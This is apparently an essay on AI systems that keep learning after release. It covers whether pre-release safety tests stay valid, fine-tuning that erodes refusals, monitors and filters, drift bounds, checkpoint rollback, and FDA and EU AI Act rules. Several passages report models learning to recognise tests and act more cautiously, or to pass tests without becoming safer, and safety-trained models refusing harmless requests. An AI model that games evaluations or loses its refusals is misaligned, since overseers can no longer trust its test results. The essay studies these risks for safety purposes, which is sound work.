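| Size of each update | Large enough to learn a task in one run | Probably much smaller | Smaller |
| Number of updates | Fixed in advance | No natural end | Larger |
| Content of the data | Sometimes bad throughout | Mostly ordinary work | Smaller for emergent misalignment, unknown for refusals |
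| Correlation in the data | Limited by the choice of dataset | High, and partly caused by the system itself | Larger |
| Order of the data | Usually shuffled | As events happen | Larger swings, lasting effect unknown |
| Credit assignment | Backpropagation | Local signals, perhaps with a broadcast reward | Unknown |

The factors in the first two rows have opposing effects on how far the weights move. Suppose a fine-tuning run takes 40 steps of length 1, all in the same direction, so the weights move 40. A system in use might take a million steps of length 0.01. If their directions are random, the weights typically move 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, a quarter as far as in the run. If they all point the same way, the weights move 10,000, 250 times as far as in the run.

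Small steps may themselves reduce misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value, 76.5 per cent of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task. But that run also had a fixed end. A system that made up for slower learning by learning for much longer might lose some of the benefit.

Correlation in the data determines which of the two calculations is more accurate. A bank's programmers may send similar requests for months, and the resulting updates would tend to change the system in the same direction. The system also affects its own data, since users who get flattering answers may come back for more, while those who dislike flattery leave.

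Shuffling matters because it mixes recent examples with older ones that can correct their effects. Without replay, the small local network described earlier learned handwritten digits well in random order but forgot most of them when they came two classes at a time. If a system forgot refusals in the same way, they would be at risk during any long period without harmful requests, because it would get no practice at refusing. A later period with such requests and the right feedback might restore them. A single test would then be weak evidence of how the system behaved a month earlier or would behave a month later.

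The effect of credit assignment is the hardest to predict. The example of the bear at the river suggests that a large predictive coding network might pick up fewer unrelated habits from narrow experience, but on the handwritten digits the choice of learning rule made almost no difference. A three-factor rule could make matters worse. Its broadcast reward reaches every recently active connection, whether or not that connection contributed to the reward, so incidental features of a popular answer could grow stronger along with the useful ones. To settle the question, researchers would have to give two networks the same safety training, one with each kind of rule, and then feed both the same unshuffled stream of requests. The digit experiments show that such comparisons are feasible on a small scale, but a digit classifier doesn't refuse requests, so these experiments can't show whether refusals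 would survive later training.

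## Whether a test before release still supports a safety claim

Later training can change a model's behaviour a great deal or hardly at all, so developers who test a system in March and then let it keep learning need to know whether the result still applies in June. Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, argued that nobody can assume that results from release still hold for a model that changes afterwards. Oxford AIGI similarly claims that evaluations expire, and that even a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon has a "half-life" once the model learns from its users.

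That comparison suggests a steady rate of decay, but how quickly a result goes out of date depends on how the system learns. Setting out the argument in steps makes it easier to see where this matters:

1. The system changes while people use it.
2. The changes can reach whatever fixes its values.
3. The changes can become large before anyone tests the system again.
4. Nothing that the developer established before release limits the changes.
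5. Therefore, the result from before release does not support a safety claim about the later system.

The old result is still some evidence, because a system that passed in March is probably more likely to pass in June than one that failed. But a safety assurance is a definite claim, such as a failure rate below 1 per cent for a year, and supporting it takes more than a reasonable guess that the system is still much the same.

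### Whether the system changes, and what the changes reach

The first premise is false for most current products. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting in language models. Even Cursor, which updates its models several times a day, serves a fixed checkpoint between updates. The premise is true by definition for a system that learns by changing its weights during use.

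Whether the second premise is true depends on what "values" means. Programmers normally keep a reward function outside the network, so changing the weights does not change it. Propensities and learned estimates do depend on the weights, and fine-tuning has changed models' propensities in many experiments. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that harmless fine-tuning disrupted the late layers that turn the models' internal representation of safety into a refusal, but did not destroy the representation itself.

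Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training does not move weights at random, because it follows a slope that changes as the weights move. If they are right, calculations based on random updates give false reassurance about a model's refusals. For example, if a model has a billion weights and only 1,000 independent directions of movement damage its refusals, a random update would typically put about a thousandth of its length into those directions. Ordinary updates might also miss the parts of the network that matter for refusals, but this calculation doesn't show that they will.

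Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a training path that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions bends towards them. Early in training, movement in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time, and the damage grows at least as fast as the square of that movement. If both grow at exactly these rates, training for ten times as long does 10,000 times as much damage.

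The proof assumes that the slope bends the path in this way, so it cannot show how often real models behave like this. The theory also concerns gradient descent and small movements of the weights, and a local learning rule might move the weights along a different path. Still, it gives a reason not to judge a long period of learning by its first few updates.

### Whether anyone retests in time

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends testing a network after every update, especially in safety-critical uses, but notes that this takes much more computing time than testing once per task. Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing after every update is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately to each user. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. At 3,000 requests per test, testing every update would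 take about 2.2 billion requests a day.

Developers could test less often, but then they would have to choose which version to compare each update with. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's movements, compares each update with the first version used on the road. It also counts the driving situations in which performance got worse. Comparing each version only with its predecessor could miss a gradual decline. If each new version may score up to 0.1 points below the last, the score could fall by 5 points over 50 updates without any update failing its comparison.

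A safety claim can lapse without an obvious failure, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, so waiting for something to go wrong isn't enough. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each piece of evidence a validity period. Evaluators review the evidence when that period ends or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first. The weights of a system that never stops learning change all the time, so treating every change as a trigger would mean constant review. To set a longer period, developers need to know how much the system could change before the period ends.

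The third premise is therefore true of some systems and false of others. Cursor already tests each new Composer checkpoint before releasing it, although its tests cover only certain properties. When developers do retest in time, the new result replaces the old one as support for the safety claim, so they still need to know how long the new result will remain valid.

### Whether anything limits the change

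Suppose a developer wants to claim that an assistant complies with at most 1 per cent of requests for malware. Testers send it 3,000 such requests, chosen independently, and it refuses all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, which is 0.9 percentage points under the claimed limit.

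How long that margin lasts depends on the updates:

| Effect of each update on the failure rate | When the rate could reach 1% | With an update every five hours | With an update every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes it by at most 0.001 points | After 900 updates | About six months | 15 hours |
| Changes it by a random amount, typically 0.001 points | Typical shift reaches the limit after about 810,000 updates | About 460 years | About a year and a half |
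| Keeps 99% of the existing shift and adds at most 0.001 points | Never | No limit | No limit |

In the worst case, every update raises the rate by the full 0.001 points, so the margin lasts 0.9/0.001 = 900 updates. If the changes are random and independent, they partly cancel out. The typical shift after *n* updates is then 0.001 × √*n* points, which reaches 0.9 when *n* is 810,000. The 810,000 figure is not a guarantee, because by then about one copy in six would be over the limit and about one in three would have crossed it at some point.

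If each update keeps only 99 per cent of the existing shift, the shift cannot grow beyond 0.1 points. At that level, an update removes 0.001 points and adds at most the same amount. The failure rate therefore never exceeds 0.2 per cent.

The developer has the same 3,000 test results in every case. If the system updates every minute, those results could support an assurance for 15 hours or for as long as the system is in use. The assurance therefore depends on the update process as well as the state that testers examined.

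The calculation assumes that users keep sending the same mix of malware requests, that the testers drew theirs at random from that mix, and that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use. The original 5 per cent risk that the test result was lucky also remains. For random changes, the calculation does not account for failure rates being unable to fall below zero.

Its most important assumption is the figure of 0.001 points, for which the original test provided no evidence. To confirm it by testing, even for one update, testers would have to send about 300,000 requests to both the old and new versions and find none on which only the new version failed.

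A small change in the weights may also have a large effect on behaviour. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" around the weights of safety-trained models. Small random changes within the basin leave safety almost unchanged, but safety drops abruptly outside it. An assistant's failure rate could therefore stay at 0.1 per cent through 899 updates and jump to 50 per cent on the 900th.

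Bach and colleagues describe a way to estimate the size of the basin by changing the weights in 100 random directions and averaging the safety margin. That average could be misleading for a system that learns. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) notes that random changes inside the basin do no harm, but fine-tuning moves the weights out of it.

If developers could prove that the weights will stay within a safe region, they would have the limit they need. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. Before any updates, a program finds a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within those ranges meets a stated requirement. If a later update takes a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the nearest edge.

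The single unit from the forgetting example shows how this works. It had weights of (0.8, 0.6) and gave the correct output of 1 for input A = (0.8, 0.6). To keep the output for A at or above 0.5, it is enough to keep the first weight at or above 0.5 and the second at or above 0.2, because the output is then at least 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Training on input B pushed the first weight down to 0. The program would move it back to 0.5, which would raise the output for A from 0.36 to 0.76 but make the output for B 0.5 instead of the correct 0.

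This guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the learning algorithm, so it should also hold for a local learning rule, provided that a program can read and reset the weights. That may be impossible on some analog hardware.

So far, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have demonstrated the method on a small digit network, the last layer of an image network, and single layers that classify text using the outputs of frozen language models. The estimates of the worst case get looser in deeper and wider networks, and the early layers may end up almost frozen. The requirement must also be something a program can score on a known mix of inputs. With 3,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, the formula for sampling error adds about 2.2 percentage points to the measured failure rate, which is more than the 1 per cent limit in the malware example.

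*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. After each update, a program clips the weights so that the policy stays within a region already certified as safe for its original task.

These methods make the fourth premise false for some small systems. The premise appears to remain true for a general-purpose assistant that keeps changing all its weights, since neither method has been shown to work at that scale. The argument depends most on this premise, because a proven limit would let an old test support a claim about a system that had changed constantly and that nobody had retested. If no limit has been proven, even a day-old result leaves some doubt about the current system.

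### Testing how a system changes

If developers cannot prove a limit, they can still gather evidence about how a system tends to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory-centred evaluation, in which evaluators would put copies of a system through long simulated deployments and let them learn. At regular intervals, they would pause the learning, measure each copy's abilities and propensities, and then resume it.

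To test the bank's coding assistant, evaluators might simulate six months of work with security specialists who object to refusals, and measure the refusal rate after each simulated week. The requests could follow a script or come from simulated users who react to the assistant's answers. In some simulations, the system would choose its own next task. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) makes a similar case for robots, which can partly decide what they experience and therefore what they learn.

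The simulations are meant to map the kinds of behaviour a system could develop and how likely each is under different conditions. They are also meant to train a monitor that forecasts how a particular copy will change. Each training example would combine the system's state and its upcoming interactions with the behaviour that evaluators measured afterwards. Once the system was in use, the monitor might warn that a copy had a 30 per cent chance of falling below an acceptable refusal rate within a month. For such warnings to be useful, about 30 per cent of them would have to come true. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that already makes such forecasts for changes within a single context window.

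They expect the map to be most useful for gradual changes through ordinary use, because it would show how often such changes lead to trouble. Forecasts would be more useful against attackers, who may choose sequences of requests that ordinary users would never send.

Long simulations also provide fewer independent observations than single requests. If evaluators run 100 simulated deployments and none goes wrong, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share that would go wrong is about 3 per cent, however many questions they ask in each deployment. For a million copies that learn separately, that upper bound is about 30,000 copies.

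The simulations may not be realistic enough either. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that months of real use create chains of connected events in a system's memory. Evaluators could generate a memory of the same size before release, but reproducing those chains would be much harder.

### Sensitivity and multiple attractors

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could remain even if the simulations were realistic. One is sensitivity to small differences. A forecast works only if similar systems with similar experiences go on to behave similarly, but in a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. A difference that doubles every ten updates grows a millionfold in about 200 updates, so measuring the initial state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 updates.

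Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how much small changes to a neural network's weights affect the outcome of training. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make small image networks reach different solutions. The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5 per cent of training, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights. The differences between the copies did not grow exponentially.

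These findings are encouraging, because a released system starts with trained weights. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and some language models became less stable after more pre-training. Kwok and colleagues compared the networks' weights, errors and representations, so their results don't show whether two copies of an assistant would keep refusing the same requests.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors. An attractor is a state, or group of states, that a system approaches from many starting points. If all the simulated deployments approach the same harmless state, evaluators may never discover that other starting points lead to a harmful one.

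The earlier example of an assistant facing doubtful requests illustrates both problems. The assistant began to prefer complying to refusing after its seventh trial of complying. If the developers now stop the random trials, a copy that has had six of these trials will keep refusing, while a copy that has had seven will keep complying and its estimate will rise towards 0.8. Evaluators who saw only the first copy would not know that one more trial leads to the opposite habit.

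Two similar copies that quickly diverge are enough to show sensitivity, and one copy that settles into harmful behaviour is enough to show that a harmful attractor exists. Ruling out either problem would require knowing every state the system could reach. An attacker could also search for rare sequences of requests that ordinary simulations would miss.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to avoid both obstacles by designing systems whose behaviour is easier to predict. One option is an update rule that makes differences shrink over time, like the updates in the malware example that keep only 99 per cent of the existing shift. They acknowledge that a general-purpose learning system that avoids these problems may be impossible to design, and say that only experiments can settle the question.

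### Objections

One objection is that frozen models already behave differently depending on their context and stored notes. If that doesn't make tests before release useless, changes in the weights might not either. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that context and memory can weaken a model's safeguards, and they want evaluators to start testing trajectories on today's systems.

But changes to notes are usually easier to inspect and undo. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* separates updates that are bounded and legible from those that are unbounded and opaque. Unbounded updates can move a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined. The distinction is one of degree, because a huge memory that people cannot read would cause many of the same problems.

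A second objection is that freezing a model also preserves its faults. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 3,000 requests. If people send the model a million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day until someone replaces it. A system that keeps learning could correct the fault sooner. *Position* (2026) argues that developers may be giving up performance if they stop reinforcement learning systems from learning after release, and recommends continuing to test these systems. One of its examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which alternates between policies in normal operation to measure their effects.

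This is a good reason to allow learning, but it doesn't show that the old test still applies. Someone has to notice the fault, and the correction may have side effects. Corrections could support the original assurance, but developers would need evidence before release that corrections would reliably outweigh harmful changes, much as the 99 per cent rule limits the shift in the malware example.

Even with a filter on its outputs, a system that keeps learning may become less safe than it was when tested, because it may start to fail in ways the filter misses. Suppose an assistant's failure rate rises to 1 per cent, but a fixed filter catches 99 per cent of the failures. Harmful failures would then reach users in 0.01 per cent of answers. If the assistant learned to fail in new ways and the filter caught only half of those failures, 0.5 per cent would get through, or 50 times as many. *Physical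 AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that adaptation can make a filter incompatible with the system or put a monitor's calibration out of date. It recommends testing an updated system together with its filter and monitor.

Filters can work well when people can define harm precisely. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a robot that kept learning under a separate safety mechanism. The robot's height and speed stayed within safe limits in the four episodes whose movements the paper shows. The safety claim then depends mainly on the safety mechanism, which developers can test on its own. Limits that cover every kind of manipulation or bad advice are much harder to write.

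Chan suggests that classifiers running during use might still help, particularly probes, which take little compute to run. She also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. She thinks neither method is likely to be sufficient.

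Repeated testing can change an assistant that learns from its test conversations. It may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. If evaluators can copy the system, they can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy. Oxford AIGI describes a less direct problem, in which a model learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and behaves more cautiously when answering them.

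Even if the system never learns from a test, developers who use the same tests to decide which updates to release will gradually select for faults that those tests miss. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a fault, and the tests catch 95 per cent of faulty updates. Over 900 updates, there is about a 36 per cent chance that at least one faulty update is released. Running the same tests again may not reveal the fault, so evaluators would also need new tests that were not used to choose the updates.

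## Limits on learning after release and the approval of changes

Developers who want a system to keep learning can limit which parts of it learn and how much those parts change, and they can stop or undo learning that goes wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that these measures are voluntary and that market pressure will lead only some developers to adopt them. Regulators therefore matter too, and some already have rules for approving products that change.

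### Freezing some parts and letting others learn

Oxford AIGI suggests requiring developers to separate "stable" components, which produce safe behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn from use. LoRA similarly keeps a language model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

Suppose the single unit from the forgetting example has its weights of (0.8, 0.6) frozen and gets two added weights that start at zero. Training on input B = (1, 0), with a target of 0, changes the added weights to (−0.8, 0). The unit now behaves as if its weights were (0, 0.6), and its output for input A = (0.8, 0.6) falls from 1 to 0.36, as it did when nothing was frozen. Freezing doesn't prevent the forgetting here, but it lets anyone recover the tested unit by deleting the added weights.

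Bach and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, in every training sequence. Their assistants still stopped refusing many requests they had refused before, though the damage was reversible because the original weights were unchanged.

Restricting the direction of the added weights can do more. If they can move only at right angles to A, repeated training on B takes them to (−0.8, 1.07), and the unit behaves as if its weights were (0, 1.67). It then outputs 0 for B and still outputs 1 for A. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did not reach this solution. But a unit with two weights has only one direction at right angles to A, so protecting a second, unrelated input would leave it unable to learn anything.

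A method called O-LoRA keeps the weights added for each new task at right angles to those for earlier tasks. Its designers meant it to protect performance on the earlier tasks, but in Bach and colleagues' experiments it also preserved refusals. The average attack success rate was 16.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 23.3 per cent for Llama 3.1, about half the rates after ordinary fine-tuning.

It is also hard to know which parts to freeze. A frozen part that turns an internal signal into a refusal will stop working if the parts that supply the signal change. Developers would have to protect the whole path from request to refusal, but nobody has mapped that path completely in a large model.

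### Keeping what the system learns in text

A developer could freeze all the weights and let the assistant learn only by writing notes, as the bank's assistant does in its project file. People could then correct or delete whatever it had learned.

This works only if somebody reads the notes. If 1,000 copies of an assistant each write ten notes a day, a person who spends 30 seconds on each note would need about 83 hours to read one day's notes. A program could read most of them, but developers would then depend on that program to notice harmful ones.

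Notes that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that stored content influences what a system retrieves later, so it can reinforce itself. For example, an assistant might note that a user dislikes security warnings. It then gives fewer warnings, the user stops mentioning them, and the assistant records that the user is satisfied. Each note is accurate, but after a few months the assistant may not warn the user about a serious flaw.

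Text is also a poor way to store some skills. A robot can know from a note to look for hairline cracks in a weld, but reading the note won't make it better at seeing them.

### Limiting the distance from the tested checkpoint

An Oxford AIGI essay proposes "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined. If it moved too far, the developer would have to retest it. The essay says that none of its proposals is fully developed, and the main unsolved problem for drift bounds is which measure of distance to use.

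One option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs. If the updated model gives output *i* the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and the tested model gives it *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, then:

KL = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Suppose the tested model refuses a harmful request 99 per cent of the time and the updated one refuses it 90 per cent of the time. The updated model is then ten times as likely to comply, and the divergence on harmful requests is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.14. But if only one request in 1,000 is harmful and nothing else has changed, the average divergence over all requests is only 0.00014.

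This may be why a KL penalty did so little to preserve refusals in Bach and colleagues' experiments, where the training data were ordinary tasks. Developers could instead measure the distance on harmful requests, but only on the kinds they had thought of.

A bound that suits one model may also be wrong for another. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on different selections of general instructions and measured each version's divergence from its safety-trained original. Within each model, the versions that diverged more gave more harmful answers. But one version of Llama 3.1 had a divergence of 0.14 and an attack success rate of 15.1 per cent, while a version of Qwen2.5 had a divergence of 0.17 and a rate of 5.8 per cent. Under a limit of 0.15 for both, the less safe version would have passed and the safer one would have failed.

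Developers can instead limit the weights or the internal representations. The weight ranges proven by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues provide a guarantee, but so far only for small systems. Anchoring representations made it harder for Si and Qin's networks to learn new tasks.

### Pulling the system back

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "contractive" for the update rules mentioned earlier, which shrink differences over time. If *f* is the update rule, and two copies in states *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> receive the same input *x*, the rule is contractive if, for some constant *c* below 1,

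|*f*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *x*) − *f*(*z*<sub>2</sub>, *x*)| ≤ *c*|*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>|

A simple version adds each lesson to the weights and then moves every weight 1 per cent of the way back to its tested value. If the lessons don't depend on the current weights, two copies that start 1 apart will be 0.37 apart after 100 identical lessons. In a real network, the lessons depend on the weights, so a pull of 1 per cent may not be enough to make the rule contractive.

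The same pull erases useful learning. A lesson loses half its effect after 69 updates, or about two weeks if the system updates every five hours and just over an hour if it updates every minute. Lessons that recur often survive because each repetition renews them, but an assistant that learned to prepare a company's annual accounts would have forgotten how by the following year. Steady pressure in one direction still produces a lasting shift, as in the earlier malware calculation, and testers would have to establish that a shift of that size was safe.

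EWC can still allow useful learning in weights that mattered little for earlier tasks, but the weights it protects may not be the ones that matter for refusals. On HarmBench, a varied set of harmful requests, attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded 31.0 per cent of the time with EWC and 27.8 per cent with no protection, although the difference may be due to chance.

What a system seeks out also affects how predictable it is. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect a system that looks for novelty to be more sensitive to small differences. They expect one that avoids surprise to be steadier, though it may settle into a state that is hard to leave. This could matter for a predictive coding system that chose its own experiences, since it learns by reducing its prediction errors.

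### Repeating safety and character training

Developers could also mix examples of good conduct into what the system learns from its users. In the earlier example of the doubtful request, about one update in nine had to come from character training to keep the assistant refusing. That adds about an eighth to the total amount of training, which is probably practical. Frequent short sessions should work better than occasional long ones, judging by how much the small digit network forgot between replay sessions.

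Most of the evidence for replay comes from ordinary skills. Bach and colleagues did not test replay, because they wanted methods that don't need a new set of safety examples at every stage. Google DeepMind's success in training chosen traits into Gemini is encouraging, but it does not show how well those traits would last through months of learning from users.

Replay also preserves the faults of the original training. Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests, and Bach and colleagues began each sequence with general instructions partly to reduce this. Replaying the original refusals could bring the problem back. Developers would also have to add new examples as users found new kinds of harmful request, and keep some examples out of training to use as tests.

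### Pausing learning and restoring a checkpoint

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to interrupt learning. Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than forecasts can reliably cover. If evaluators can predict its behaviour for 500 updates, it learns for that many, then either pauses until it has been tested again or returns to an earlier state. A circuit breaker pauses or reverses learning when a monitor finds that the system has become hard to predict or is approaching an unstudied state.

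False alarms make a circuit breaker disruptive. A system that updates every five hours makes about 1,750 updates a year, so a monitor that raises a false alarm after 1 per cent of them would interrupt learning about 18 times a year. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt learning less often but miss more real problems. The monitor also needs regular recalibration, because drift can make it unreliable.

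Restoring a checkpoint is harder if the problem began long before the alarm. Suppose an assistant's refusals start to weaken at update 100, but the monitor doesn't detect it until update 160. Developers would have to go back to update 99 and lose more than 12 days of learning. Oxford AIGI proposes keeping detailed logs of what a model learns, which would help developers find the right checkpoint and repeat the harmless part of the training. But the same users and the same reward would push the restored system toward weaker refusals again unless the developers also changed the cause.

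### When nobody can copy the weights

Some of these measures depend on access to the weights. Several of them could not be used on a mortal system, whose learned settings work only on one piece of hardware.

| Measure | Does it work if nobody can read or copy the weights? |
|---|---|
| Freezing some parts | Yes, if the hardware keeps those parts fixed |
| Keeping what the system learns in text | Yes, because people can still copy the text |
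| Limiting the distance from the tested state | Only for outputs, using recorded answers from the original test |
| Pulling weights back | Only if each connection stores its own starting value |
| Replaying safety training | Yes, because it needs only examples and feedback |
| Pausing learning | Yes, if the device has a switch for its learning circuits |
| Restoring a checkpoint | No |

Developers of such a system could stop it from getting worse but could not return it to the state that testers approved. They would have to retrain or replace the device. Pausing learning might not be enough to prevent further changes, since ageing can alter some analog hardware even when it isn't learning.

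A similar problem can arise on ordinary digital computers for legal and commercial reasons. Wilf-Townsend asks whether AI companies will host each customer's version of a model or whether the learning will happen on machines that users control. In the second case, the weights are easy to copy, but the developer may have no right to see them. Users might also be able to remove replay or a circuit breaker if they found it inconvenient.

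### Whether limits remove the benefit of learning

People want a system to learn after deployment because it meets situations its developers did not prepare it for. One objection is that if every limit keeps the system close to the tested checkpoint, it will learn too little to justify the trouble.

Bach and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off is not always so severe. The table compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the change in attack success rate, where a fall is an improvement. The second is the change in average score on tasks the assistants had been trained on, where a rise is an improvement.

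| Method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | −3.2 / +1.9 | −0.6 / −0.1 | +1.2 / +0.6 |
| EWC | −19.3 / +0.4 | −4.0 / −0.3 | −2.5 / +0.8 |
| O-LoRA | −20.2 / −3.4 | −20.9 / +1.4 | −9.8 / +4.6 |
| Examples with moderate gradients | −26.5 / +1.8 | −25.9 / −0.1 | −10.6 / +3.9 |

Limiting learning often raised task scores because, without the limit, the assistants had also been forgetting useful skills. When Qwen3 learned medical questions through ordinary fine-tuning, its mathematics score fell by 32.5 points. When it learned only from examples with moderate gradients, the score fell by 2.5 points. A limit on learning can therefore protect both skills and refusals. But the experiments covered only four tasks, and a limit that does little harm over four tasks might do much more over years of learning.

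Another answer to the objection is that most work doesn't need unlimited learning. Oxford AIGI's own example of what users want is a coding assistant that knows about recently released libraries, follows a team's conventions and stops repeating a mistake after a correction. An assistant could learn all three from notes. If most office work is like this, readable and limited updates may be enough for most commercial uses, and developers could change the weights only in occasional, fully tested new versions.

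This view is weaker for robots, which need physical skills, and for research, where a system might have to master ideas nobody has yet written down clearly. Competition could also push developers to loosen their limits if a company that allowed freer learning had a noticeably better product. But a developer can start with notes and add other kinds of learning where notes fall short, which is safer than starting with unlimited changes to the weights.

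### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve changes to a medical device in advance. The maker normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again.

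The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The National Law Review reports that the agency issued the current version on 18 August 2025, and the FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will apply to all devices or only to particular sites or patients.
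- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the criteria that the update has to meet.
- The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes might affect one another and what they could do together.

The guidance is not binding, and a device maker can choose not to have a plan. But a maker that departs from its authorised plan can face serious consequences, including seizure of the device. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA's priorities for 2026 included finishing guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

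One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the margin is 3 points, the retrained software's sensitivity must be above 87 per cent. If testers measure 89.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 88 to 91, the update passes because the whole interval is above 87. If the interval is from 86 to 93, the update fails because the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

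In another version of the example, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this new ability, but the plan did not mention it or say how to test it. The maker therefore has to apply again, even though the software is no less sensitive and raises no more false alarms than before.

The FDA also wants makers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. This would catch the gradual decline described earlier. If an update fails its tests because of a fault in the change itself, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

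The guidance covers devices that update automatically, a process it also calls "continuous learning". The FDA says it will consider plans for such updates, suggests that makers set boundaries on them, and encourages makers to discuss the details with the agency first. But none of the guidance's six hypothetical examples involves a device that retrains itself during use. When the guidance came out in December 2024, MedTech Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. The scheme therefore provides better evidence about approving planned retraining than about approving a system that learns continuously.

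### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to the system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to describe the changes in detail and explain how the system will continue to comply with the Act.

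Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change is a substantial modification only if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider would therefore have to notice the change and work out its effects before knowing whether a new assessment was necessary.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. They must also address any loops that remain. For example, suppose two equally qualified groups send in the same number of job applications, and a system shows recruiters 10 per cent of the first group's and 5 per cent of the second's. Recruiters can hire only people they see, so the system's new data may contain twice as many successful applicants from the first group. If the system learns from these data, it may rank the second group even lower.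 The provider could collect less biased data by showing recruiters some applications at random.

These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so a general assistant does not have to meet the high-risk requirements just because it keeps learning.

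### Whether a plan could describe a change of values

Both schemes work best when a developer knows what change it wants. The maker of the hospital software, for example, wants fewer false alarms and can measure them. But developers rarely plan for an assistant's values to change, and the changes that worry them most are ones they did not foresee.

A plan could still set limits on particular propensities. For the bank's coding assistant, the plan might allow updates that teach a team's conventions as long as the assistant complies with no more than 1 per cent of a fresh set of malware requests. This resembles the FDA's rule that sensitivity must stay within a margin. But such limits cover only the propensities the developer thought to measure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process when it updated GPT-4o, so a plan written at the time would probably have left sycophancy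 out too.

The learning signal is easier to describe, because developers write the reward function and can promise not to change it. This promise would not keep propensities fixed, since users' behaviour also affects which actions earn a reward. Learned estimates are the hardest to include, because nobody can yet list everything a large network has learned to favour. If developers wanted an assistant to improve its values through reflection, they could describe the process in advance but not its conclusions.

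A medical device also has a narrow intended use, such as warning about unstable patients, so an approved change can only do so much. But a general assistant's intended use covers so many subjects that its values could change a great deal and it would still be within that use.

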